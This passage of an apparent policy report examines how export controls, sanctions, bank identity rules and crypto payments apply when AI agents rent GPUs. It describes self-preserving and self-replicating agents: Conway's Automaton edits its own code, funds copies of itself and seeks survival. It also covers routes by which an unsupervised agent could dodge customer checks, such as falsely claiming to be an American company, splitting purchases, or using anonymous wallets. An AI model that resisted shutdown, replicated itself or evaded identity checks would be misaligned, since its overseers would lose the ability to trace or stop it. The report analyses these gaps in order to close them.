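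Commerce also accepted a request to leave the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies out of the rule. This stays within the limits of the executive order, but an agent choosing a supplier from a catalogue could end up with a company outside the rule without looking for one. An agent that compares prices and sign-up steps might even favour such suppliers because they ask fewer questions.

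### The export rule of November 2026

For years, American export law controlled the sale of advanced chips but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent its American chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to import them.

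The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a group of countries under an American arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

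Under this test, a provider can't rely on the account address alone. If the transcription company is registered in Singapore but belongs to a holding company in Shenzhen, it counts as Chinese. Employing a Chinese engineer does not make a Canadian firm Chinese. Citizenship matters less than under the 2024 proposal, and corporate structure matters more.

Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which means finding out whether anyone from the listed places owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The Bureau's summary has no equivalent of the 2024 proposal's 25% cut-off. A small Chinese shareholding might therefore deserve investigation, even though the licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Under American export law, people also count as knowing a fact if they were aware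 that it was highly probable, and this awareness is inferred when they deliberately ignored the evidence. A data center therefore could not safely claim ignorance if it had avoided asking about ownership.

If a data center begins to provide a significant volume of computing power to such companies after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

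*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips. The total can cover one data center or several "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's cluster between two linked data centers.

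A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The table gives the TPP of three generations of Nvidia chips, calculated from the company's published speeds without the zero-skipping shortcut that doubles some advertised figures.

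| Chip | Peak speed | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H100 or H200** | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 15,832 | 758 |
| **B200** | 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 36,000 | 334 |
| **Rubin** | 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second | 140,000 | 86 |

The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, uses the speed Nvidia quotes for training. Using the higher speed it quotes for running finished models would lower the figure to about 60. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold covers clusters with fewer and fewer chips.

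The transcription company's single H100 comes to 0.13% of the threshold, and if its agent rented twenty servers with one H100 each, they would come to 2.6%. The order for two thousand GPUs that ought to make a provider suspicious would be more than twice the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 758 H100s, which would cost about $57,000 a day at the example's price of $150 per H100 for two days. The default $100 a month under Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe would pay for two and a half minutes of that.

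TPP measures how much hardware a customer has at its disposal, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A company could rent 757 H100s for a year without crossing the threshold, but would cross it by renting 758 for an afternoon. That makes sense if the aim is to keep large clusters away from Chinese AI developers. It is much less useful against an agent that nobody controls, because one server with eight H100s can run a large language model and is only about 1% of the threshold.

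It is less clear whether a small rental could matter as part of a larger total. The Bureau's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. But Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. The firm also recommends that the industry comment on how the aggregation works. If all these customers count together, a Chinese-owned transcription company could in principle rent the 758th chip. The data center would then have to know who owned even its smallest customers, which it could not learn from an automatic sign-up that records only an email address.

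The rule seems to have little effect on data centers inside the United States. Its controls apply to exporting a chip or transferring it within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as preventing evasion through data centers in third countries. When a Chinese-owned customer rents a server that never left Virginia, the question is still the older one of whether access alone can be an export.

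Ownership checks are also hard to carry out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If sellers could lose track of that much hardware, data centers will probably struggle to trace the owners of customers they deal with only over the internet. The Bureau has also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

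American policy has also loosened in some respects. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November rule may change too, since it is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

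### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that would answer the question about the server in Virginia more directly. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, they argued that the main export control statute does not explicitly cover remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act to Extend Export*, 2025). This may explain why the November rule controls where chips go and how data centers use them.

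The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. Congress Docket's page on the bill describes this as a foreign person's access to an item under American jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet. That would include a foreign person's remote use of a chip in Virginia, even though the chip never leaves the country.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. The bill would widen the government's authority, so its effect on a two-day rental would depend on the regulations that followed. Like the 2024 proposal, it depends on knowing whether a foreign person is at the other end.

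### Economic sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) forbids Americans from dealing with the people, companies and governments on its lists, and largely forbids trade with places such as Iran and Cuba. If listed parties together own at least half of a company, OFAC treats the company as blocked even if it is not listed itself. These rules have no minimum purchase, so they cover the transcription company's $150 rental.

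OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked party, so providers have a strong reason to check their customers. It does not prescribe a sign-up form or require every business to use screening software. Providers normally compare the names of the customer and any known owners with the sanctions lists, and look for signs that the customer is in an embargoed place.

Screening by simple comparison can miss sanctioned customers and places. Amazon paid about $134,500 in 2020 to settle a case over its retail and other services, partly because its software missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea", recognising neither the city nor the unusual spelling of Crimea. Microsoft paid OFAC nearly $3 million in 2023 over sales to blocked parties and embargoed places. It had often sold through other companies without getting full details of the final customers, and its screening missed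 some names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. A provider that accepts users from many orchestrators could easily repeat these ordinary record-keeping failures.

AI agents make IP addresses, one of the better clues to a customer's location, less reliable. In 2020 the cryptocurrency company BitGo settled a case in which it had users' IP addresses for security purposes but had not used them to detect customers in embargoed places. An IP address can help locate a person who signs up from their own laptop. But if someone in Tehran directs an agent that runs on a server in Virginia, the provider may see only the server's address. The 2024 proposal's requirement to log IP addresses has the same weakness.

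Sanctions law also provides a rare court ruling on software that nobody controls. In 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring cryptocurrency payments, including programs on the Ethereum blockchain that no one could alter or remove. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that OFAC could not block these programs as property because nobody could own them, and OFAC removed the listing the following year. An agent on a rented server differs because its host can shut it down. Still, the ruling suggests that sanctions law, which targets people and their property, may be hard to apply to case D, where there is no principal to list.

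### India and China

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that come much closer to general KYC for compute. They apply to data centers, cloud companies, and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's location). These businesses must record customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers, the dates of the rental, and the IP addresses they assign. They must also record the email address and IP address used at registration and the time of registration, and ask about the customer's ownership and why it is renting the service. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

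The directions took effect in June 2022, though CERT-In gave businesses until late September to start validating customer details. They do not exempt small rentals. If the transcription company used an Indian cloud provider, it would have to tell the provider that it wanted to retrain a speech model, and the provider would keep that answer with the company's name and ownership.

India's experience partly supports the fear that such rules drive business away. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from the country rather than keep the records. But those companies sell privacy, so the rule undermined the main reason people bought their product. A business that rents GPUs has less to lose by knowing its customers, and an honest customer, such as a transcription company, has little reason to object beyond the inconvenience.

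China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires providers of cloud services and server hosting to ask users for their real identities and to refuse those who will not supply them. Companies typically give their registration details, and individuals give an identity number. Alibaba Cloud requires this registration before it sells servers in mainland China. Since July 2025, the government has also run a voluntary digital identity service that can confirm to an online platform that a user is a real person without revealing the user's name.

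These rules would let the provider identify and reach the transcription company. They would also stop many agents from signing up alone, because an agent with only an email address and a card could not finish the registration. But an agent that held its principal's documents might complete some of it, and any agent could rent servers on an account that a human had already registered.

### When software completes the sign-up

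The American proposal mentions AI that evades human control only as something a customer might train, and it makes no provision for AI that fills in the form itself. An agent cannot be the customer under the proposal's definitions, because it is neither a natural person nor an organisation. If the transcription company's agent opens an account on the company's behalf, the natural reading is that the company is the customer and the agent is a means of signing up, much like a browser.

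In cases A and B the provider would get the right company's name, whether or not the agent followed its instructions. The proposal would not require the provider to ask what those instructions were or whether an agent was involved. Its reporting duty covers training by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, so buying through an agent would not avoid a report. Under that wording, the provider would identify who benefits from the purchase but not what they authorised.

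The identity check was designed for case C, where a hidden principal would at least have to invent or steal a convincing identity. In case D, a provider that followed its procedure would find nobody to verify and would have to refuse or restrict the account. The agent's obvious workaround would be to claim to be an American company, since the verification duties mainly concern foreigners. Periodic rechecks might eventually catch an agent whose owner had dissolved the company, but the proposal lets each provider decide when to do them.

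Cloudflare's automatic sign-up would also have to change for foreign customers, because the proposal calls for verification before the account opens. Cloudflare could delay opening the account, or perhaps grant restricted access while it checked. Either option would reduce the speed that makes automatic sign-up useful to agents.

The export rule and the sanctions lists depend on the customer's location, ownership and identity, so they apply whether a person or a program rents the server. Separate proposals now address agents specifically. Of the rules already in force, India's come closest to recording what the principal wanted, because the provider must ask the purpose of the rental. But the agent may answer that question itself. The provider's file could be complete even if the agent truthfully entered "retraining a speech model" and then rented twenty servers when the founders had asked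 for one.

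## Identity checks made by payment firms, banks and resellers

Most compute providers never look at an identity document. They treat a login, a card or a reseller's order as a sign that another company has checked the buyer, usually for its own reasons. US banks have relied on one another's checks for more than twenty years, under rules that specify when they may do so. Those rules don't bind compute providers, but they are a useful guide to how far to trust another company's check.

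### Who counts as the customer

A US bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. The federal rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), gives the bank "a reasonable time" afterwards to verify these details. The bank should decide in advance what the customer may do with the account until then. An instant account like Cloudflare's could fit that sequence if somebody supplied the details first.

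The person who fills in the form may be acting for the customer. FinCEN's *Guidance on Customer Identification Regulations Financial Crimes Enforcement Network FAQs* says that someone who uses a power of attorney to open an account for a competent adult is "merely an agent", and that the customer is the named owner. By the same reasoning, the transcription company would be the customer when its software fills in the form, although the regulators had human agents in mind.

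If an individual opens an account for someone who lacks legal capacity, such as a minor, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer under the definition in FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*. An AI agent is not a legal person either, so if a founder opened an account for an agent to use as its own, the bank would probably have to treat the founder as the customer.

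Regulators have considered people who don't know they have an account. When a pension plan cannot find a former employee, it sometimes moves her money to a bank. FinCEN says she opens the account only when she contacts the bank to claim the money, so the bank doesn't have to identify her until then. This guidance applies only to pensions, but an automatic cloud sign-up can similarly make a founder the customer of a provider she doesn't know about, because her agent picked it. Unlike the pension money, which sits untouched until its owner appears, the server is already in use before the founder contacts the provider.

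Companies also let employees sign for their accounts. In 2002, regulators proposed that banks verify every signatory. The next year, the U.S. Treasury Department and the banking regulators issued the final rule, *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*, which describes the objections. Banks said that signatories change over time, are rarely present when an account opens, and would have to give personal details to their employer's bank. Credit card banks added that people can use someone else's card by phone or online without being a signatory, so checking signatories would not show who was using the card.

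The regulators dropped the proposal. A bank now has to look into the people with authority over a company's account only when it cannot verify the company in other ways. An agent that holds a company's card is in much the same position as an employee who signs for the company, because the bank knows the company and lets it decide who may spend its money.

### When one company may rely on another's check

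A bank may rely on another financial institution to identify a customer they share if that reliance is reasonable. The other institution must have an anti-money-laundering programme and answer to a federal financial regulator. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it runs the programme and will carry out the bank's identification steps. The bank remains responsible for the other institution's mistakes in identifying the customer unless the arrangement meets all these conditions.

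A bank can ask a car dealer to check the identity of someone who wants a car loan. The dealer then acts as the bank's agent, and the bank is responsible for the dealer's mistakes. FinCEN also lets banks use a digital certificate to help verify a customer, but the bank must make sure that the issuer checked the customer's identity as carefully as the bank would.

An orchestrator's identification of a user comes with fewer guarantees. In its announcement, Cloudflare does not mention yearly certification or specify who is responsible if the orchestrator misidentifies a user. A payments company such as Stripe usually has its own anti-money-laundering duties, but a start-up that makes a coding tool normally has none. The start-up therefore could not qualify under the bank reliance rule, however carefully it checked its users. The car dealer arrangement would probably suit compute better. Under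 it, Cloudflare could accept any orchestrator it trusted, and would have a reason to choose carefully because it would be responsible for the result.

A card payment gives the provider even less information about the buyer. The bank that issued the card identified the cardholder, perhaps with details from a third party, which the rule allows for credit cards. But when the bank approves a payment, it does not promise the provider that the cardholder is the buyer. The provider learns only that it will probably be paid. A prepaid gift card may have no named cardholder.

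The closest banking equivalent to a compute reseller is a deposit broker, which places many people's savings with banks. The U.S. Treasury Department treats the broker as the bank's customer and does not generally require the bank to identify the savers whose money the broker places. A data center that followed this model would need to know only its reseller. The comparison slightly understates the risk of reselling compute, because a reseller's customer can use a server to attack somebody, while savers can do little harm with deposited money. This is a good reason for the 2024 proposal to require more of resellers than the bank rule requires of deposit brokers.

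### One rental through three intermediaries

Suppose the transcription company's agent finds a cheap GPU at a small reseller that takes orders through Stripe. The reseller rents its machines from a large data center. A founder has raised Stripe's spending cap, and the company pays with a business card from its bank. The bank, Stripe and the reseller are intermediaries between the transcription company and the data center that runs its job.

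| | What it knows about the buyer | What it knows about the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | The company's legal name, address and tax number, and at least one person who runs it | The amount, the date and who received the payment |
| **Stripe** | The user's email address and card, and anything else Stripe collected | Which provider and service the agent chose |
| **Reseller** | An email address, a payment token and whatever else Stripe passes on | The type of server and the hours of use |
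| **Data center** | The reseller's name | Which machine ran, for how long, and how much traffic it sent |

The bank has the best evidence of who the buyer is but knows almost nothing about what the buyer bought. The data center operator, who is most likely to notice that the server is attacking someone, doesn't know the transcription company exists.

To trace an attack, an investigator would start at the data center and work back through the reseller and Stripe to the bank. Each company might be in a different country and might want a court order before sharing its records. If the reseller has shut down or has deleted its records, the investigator can't trace the customer any further. The bank's records would probably last longest, because a bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes.

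The chain can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. The data center may assume that the reseller checked the buyer, the reseller may assume that Stripe did, and Stripe may have needed only enough information to take a payment. The bank checked the buyer properly, but for the purpose of opening a bank account. It has no contract with the data center and may not know that its customer rents servers.

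### Finding the people behind a company

Even the bank's file identifies only a company, unless the bank also asks who owns or controls it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) uses the same 25% ownership test as the 2024 proposal, counting shares held through other companies. A separate control test covers one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive, so every company has at least one beneficial owner for this purpose.

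Indirect holdings count in proportion. If a founder holds 15% of the transcription company herself and owns half of a holding company that has another 30%, her total is 15% + (½ × 30%) = 30%, and the bank must identify her. But if the six people who work at the company own equal shares, each has 16.7% and none passes the ownership test, so the bank would have to record only the person who runs the firm.

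A bank may rely on what a company's representative says about who owns the company, unless the bank knows of a reason to doubt this. It does not have to investigate the ownership structure, and a photocopy of a driver's licence can be enough to verify an owner's identity. FinCEN insists that companies name their real owners rather than "straw men", but someone who lies carefully could still pass the bank's checks.

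The checks have also become less frequent. Since February 2026, banks may skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier information or their own risk procedures require a new check. They also do not have to repeat the check during a routine review, so a bank could overlook an abandoned agent as easily as a compute provider could.

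Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to give the government its own record of who owns American companies, and the owners' names went into a FinCEN database. In March 2025, an interim rule limited the reporting requirement to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, according to Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In August 2026, FinCEN made the change permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies must still report their foreign owners.

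The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) announces a suit by 21 attorneys general, who say that the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and that the data is due to be deleted by February 2027. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they want a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the 2025 and 2026 rules. They also argue that deleting the data would violate federal record-keeping requirements.

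Compute providers lose little directly, since the law never gave cloud companies access to the database. Banks must still ask their customers about ownership. Investigators lose more, because if a shell company in Ohio rented a server for an attack, they could have used the database to look up its owners without first finding its bank.

### Companies run by software

Firms that ask about a company's owners and managers assume that a human is in charge of it. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law does not guarantee this. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

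In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act on the output of a particular program. The person then withdraws. If the company survives, it can still own property and sign contracts, but the program's output alone determines what it does. Where the law requires an LLC to have a member, Bayern suggested that two LLCs could own each other.

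Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, treated this as a serious danger in his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*. He argued that software could control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. If one place banned such companies, he wrote, they could move to another. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies would be greatest.

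If Bayern and LoPucki are right, an agent that nobody directs (case D) could obtain a company that looks very like an accountable customer. It could give a compute provider the company's genuine name, registration number and address. The provider could sue the company, and perhaps collect if the company had money. But nobody could be questioned about the agent's behaviour or ordered to stop it.

Several objections make this less likely than it sounds. Many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days, and courts may refuse to let two empty companies meet the membership requirement by owning each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that Bayern misreads the LLC statutes. Bayern relies heavily on what the statutes don't forbid, and a judge would have good reason to ask what legislators intended. But a judge can only consider this if someone brings a case,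 and a company that files its papers and pays its fees may go unnoticed for years.

Banks are a more practical obstacle for a company that only software controls. The ownership test may identify nobody, and if a trust owns the company, the trustee can be another company. But FinCEN still requires the bank to identify a natural person under the control test, and expects that person to be a senior official responsible for how the organisation is run. A company controlled only by software has no such person, so it could open an account only if someone fraudulently claimed to be in charge. It could also keep an account that a human had opened before leaving.

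It is also unclear why anyone would give an agent its own company. A criminal who wants to hide can already use a shell company with a paid director, and an agent with a founder's card can rent a server without a company. The scheme is most useful to an agent with no human helper, but a human has to set it up. LoPucki's concern is strongest for compute providers that accept company documents without asking for a person's name. The bank's control test would protect these providers only if they required payment from a bank account.

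### Bank accounts that agents operate

Companies that offer bank accounts for agents have so far kept a human business as the customer. Meow, which provides business accounts through Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank, lets an agent operate an account but not own one. Meow's *What Compliance Implications Come With Letting an AI Agent Operate a Business* says that the account holder is always the verified business and remains responsible for everything the agent does. A human must complete the identity check, which Meow runs through Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to bank accounts.

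The business then decides what each agent may do. It can set spending limits, give each agent its own access key with restricted permissions, and require one party to start a payment and another to approve it. It can also cut off an agent immediately. If the transcription company used such an account, its agent could prepare the $150 payment for the GPU and a founder could approve it.

This is Meow's own description of its product, and the company has an interest in reassuring customers. But the arrangement follows the bank rules closely. The agent acts like someone with a power of attorney, so the bank does not need a new kind of customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) similarly argues that a software agent cannot simply become a party to a regulated financial transaction, because somebody must first open an account and pass the identity checks.

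Some people in banking want to go further. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov of the advisory firm Klaros Group argues that anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. He also wants banks to check an agent's origin and permissions and monitor its behaviour. He points out that fraud detection systems look for departures from normal human habits, so they may flag a legitimate agent as fraudulent if it moves money every few minutes.

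A link between agent and customer would help the bank, but a compute provider would not see it. When the transcription company's agent pays from a Meow account, the provider receives an ordinary payment. It does not automatically learn that a human passed Plaid's check, or that the agent was allowed to spend only $150. The bank or Meow would have to send that information with the payment.

### One buyer spread over many accounts

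Even if every provider checked its customers properly, each would see only its own sales. Suppose ten unrelated providers each investigate any customer that rents more than 100 GPUs. A buyer who wants 800 Nvidia H100s can rent 80 from each, so none of them investigates. If the buyer also splits the 80 GPUs at each provider among four companies, each of the 40 accounts has only 20 GPUs.

| Who is counting | GPUs they see |
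|---|---|
| **A provider looking at one account** | 20 |
| **A provider that links the four companies** | 80 |
| **Someone who can see all ten providers** | 800 |

The November export rule sets a threshold that 758 H100s in a single data center are enough to cross, so 800 would exceed it. If the 800 were spread evenly over ten data centers, each would hold about a tenth of the threshold. The rule adds up chips in linked data centers, but that does not help if the providers are unrelated.

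Ownership checks could show a provider that the same person controls all four companies, if the companies answered honestly and the provider compared their files. But the provider has no way to know what that person rents from other providers. Each company could also name a different person as the one in control, and then the provider's files would not connect them.

Splitting a purchase makes it harder to train a large AI model, because the chips need very fast connections to work together, so ten clusters in different places are a poor substitute for one big one. Splitting is much less of a problem for someone who wants to run many copies of an agent, since each copy can work on its own server. It therefore weakens checks on self-copying agents more than checks on large training runs.

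Banks have a similar problem with customers who split up cash deposits to avoid being reported. American law makes this a crime. It also allows financial institutions, but not cloud companies, to share information about suspected money laundering.

Some intermediaries could see more of a buyer's purchases than any one compute provider could. If the buyer made all the purchases through one Stripe login, Stripe could add them up. A bank could notice that one customer was paying ten GPU companies, but it wouldn't know how many chips the payments covered. If the buyer used several logins and banks, these records would be split too, and someone would have to compare them across companies to find the total.

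## Compute paid for in cryptocurrency without a named customer

A card payment usually leaves the buyer's name with at least one bank, but an agent that pays in cryptocurrency may leave no name anywhere, because it can hold its own money and pay a provider without an account, card or email address. Few providers sell compute this way so far. Those that do come closest to serving an agent that nobody directs (case D), though such an agent still depends on several companies that could help identify someone or cut the agent off.

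### Wallets that software can hold

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a pair of keys. The private key is a very large random number, and software derives the public key from it. The software then derives a shorter string from the public key, called the address, which works like an account number. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from an address to its private key. The money is an entry in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It moves when someone signs a transfer with the private key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing that key.

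A program can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval. If the transcription company's founder and her agent hold the same key, nobody can tell from the blockchain which of them signed a transaction. One person can create thousands of wallets, and an agent that copies itself along with its key gives the copy access to the same money. Gong notes that public blockchains, unlike regulated finance, already let software-controlled addresses transact without a human's account.

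Agents usually pay in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to match the value of a currency. The most common is USDC, which tracks the dollar and is issued by the American company Circle.

### How an x402 payment works

The x402 protocol is a standard way for a website or online service to charge software for access. It originated at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and launched in May 2025. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, the Linux Foundation now hosts it, with about 40 members including Cloudflare, Stripe, Visa, Google and AWS. The name comes from 402, the web's long-unused code for "Payment Required".

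Suppose a GPU host used x402 to sell the two-day rental for $150. Following the steps in Cloudflare's *x402*, the sale would go like this:

1. The agent asks the host for the server.
2. The host replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. USDC has six decimal places, so the price would appear as 150000000.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
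4. The host verifies the payment. It can do this itself or use a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for sellers.
5. The host or the facilitator settles the payment by submitting the transfer to the blockchain, which moves the USDC from the agent's wallet to the host's.
6. The host sends the agent access to the server, with a receipt.

The signed authorisation contains both addresses, the amount, its start and expiry times, and a random number that stops anyone from using it twice. In the x402 specification's example, an authorisation to pay one cent is valid for 65 seconds. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the timing and whether the payment matches the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. The facilitator never holds the money. It submits the transfer itself, so the agent doesn't need a second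 cryptocurrency to pay the blockchain's fees.

The order of the last steps can vary. In Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the seller does the work after verification but before settlement. That is a small risk for a one-cent database query, but a wallet that holds $150 at verification could be empty two days later, so a GPU host would do better to settle first. In another version, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, which would suit a server rented by the hour.

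The host learns the payer's address, the amount, the time, the IP address behind the request and a transaction number that it can look up on the blockchain. The messages have no required field for a name, an email address or the agent's instructions. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the agent. A host can add a login or ask for more information, but it doesn't have to.

A host that accepts cryptocurrency without a named customer can charge the buyer but can't name or contact them, so it has no accountable customer. All four cases from the first section would look the same to it. Because the ledger is public, the host can see the paying address's whole payment history, which a card payment would not show. But a new wallet has no history and is free to create.

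Most x402 purchases are tiny. Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on the two blockchains it counts, an average of about 28 cents. The $150 rental would be more than 500 times that average.

### Conway and its Automaton

In February 2026 a project called Conway tried to combine wallets, x402 and rented servers into Automaton, an agent that pays its own costs. Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, announced it as an AI that earns its existence and replicates without a human. Automaton rents its servers from a service called Conway Cloud.

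In *Automaton*, Conway Research describes how its agent is meant to work. A person starts the program, gives it a name and a first instruction (the "genesis prompt"), and enters their own wallet address as the creator's. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and signs a message with it to obtain an API key from Conway. It can then rent Linux servers, call AI models, register domain names and pay in stablecoins without a human account.

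The agent has to earn money to keep running. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and at zero it stops. It can edit its own code while running. A successful agent can start a copy of itself by renting another server, sending money to a new wallet there and writing a genesis prompt. The copy then has to cover its own costs.

Much of this comes from the developer's description of the design. The code is public, so outsiders can see how it handles wallets, balances and copies, but not whether the agents earn enough to survive. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, wrote within days of the launch that the individual parts already existed and that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. Wen later said he had bought more physical servers and that the service was expanding. At least one early user found that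 new servers vanished from Conway's dashboard and that attempts to buy credit there failed.

There seems to have been no independent evidence since then that an automaton has paid its own costs for long or funded a copy from its earnings. The software is still available, but it is unclear how many automatons are running or whose money pays for them. An agent whose creator tops up its wallet every week would look much the same on the blockchain as one with a paying customer.

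The claim that no human is needed is also somewhat doubtful, because somebody has to start the first automaton, write its instructions and probably give it money. Conway provides commands that let this creator check on the agent, read its logs and add funds. If the creator stays anonymous but in charge, this is closer to a hidden principal (case C). It becomes case D if the creator loses interest and the agent or its copies carry on. Who would be liable for releasing it is a separate legal question.

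Automaton comes with a "constitution" of three laws that every copy inherits. The first forbids harm, fraud and breaking into other systems, even if obeying means the agent runs out of money. The software is supposed to stop an automaton from editing these laws, but the licence lets anyone change the code, so a fraudster could delete the laws before starting the agent. The first law is also in tension with the project's description of an almost bankrupt automaton as "seeking any path to revenue".

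Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the whole direction. According to Christopher, he argued that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI rather than enable unchecked autonomy. With a longer loop, an agent can do more before anyone notices and corrects a mistake. This applies even to an automaton that tries to follow its instructions but misunderstands them, and copies make the problem worse because each one gets its instructions from another agent.

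Christopher also worries that an automaton's goal is to survive, while most agents only have to finish a task, because AI models have already gone to some lengths in tests to avoid being switched off. He would still like to see more such experiments in controlled settings. He reports that Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied to Buterin by defending the project as an experiment, arguing that much progress in cryptocurrency came from people who released something odd before others saw the point.

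Autonomy is arguably safer when it is developed in the open, where others can study the code and find problems before someone builds the same thing in secret. This is a fair argument for publishing the agent's code, but a weaker one for renting servers to anonymous copies of it, because researchers can study the design without them. Automaton is also only partly open. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* contrasts its open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system".

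### Other sellers and open GPU marketplaces

One of Conway's competitors, the Bitcoin payments company Alby, advertises small computing environments for agents, billed by the second, with no account setup. These can run an agent that calls a model elsewhere, but Conway's description lists no GPUs, and the transcription company needs one.

An agent could rent a GPU through an open marketplace, which matches renters with owners of spare chips, such as data centers or people with gaming computers at home. Some marketplaces require an email address and a payment card, while others accept a cryptocurrency wallet as the buyer's account. With a wallet account, the GPU's owner may know nothing about the renter, and the marketplace may have only the wallet's address.

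These machines are often far apart and belong to different people. That isn't a problem for the transcription company's small job, or for an agent spreading copies of itself across many hosts. Stopping those copies could mean contacting dozens of owners in different countries.

### Where someone could still identify or stop the buyer

People normally get stablecoins from an exchange, a company that swaps them for ordinary money. American exchanges have to identify their customers, much as banks do. If a founder bought $150 of USDC at an exchange and sent it to her agent's wallet, an investigator could trace the payment back to the exchange on the public ledger and ask the exchange for her name. This could be quicker than tracing the previous section's card payment through the reseller, Stripe and the bank.

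The trail is easy to obscure, for example by sending the money through a mixing service such as Tornado Cash. An automaton that earned USDC and spent it on servers would also not need an exchange after its first deposit. The ledger would still show which addresses had paid it. If it funded copies, their wallets would be traceable to its own, and perhaps from there to the creator's.

Unlike exchanges, stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens at any address on the blockchains where they issue them. In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in wallets connected with Tornado Cash. Circle could similarly stop an agent from paying in USDC by freezing its wallet, without knowing whose agent it was. But somebody would have to find the address before the agent moved the money. Sellers can also accept other tokens through x402, including some that no issuer can freeze.

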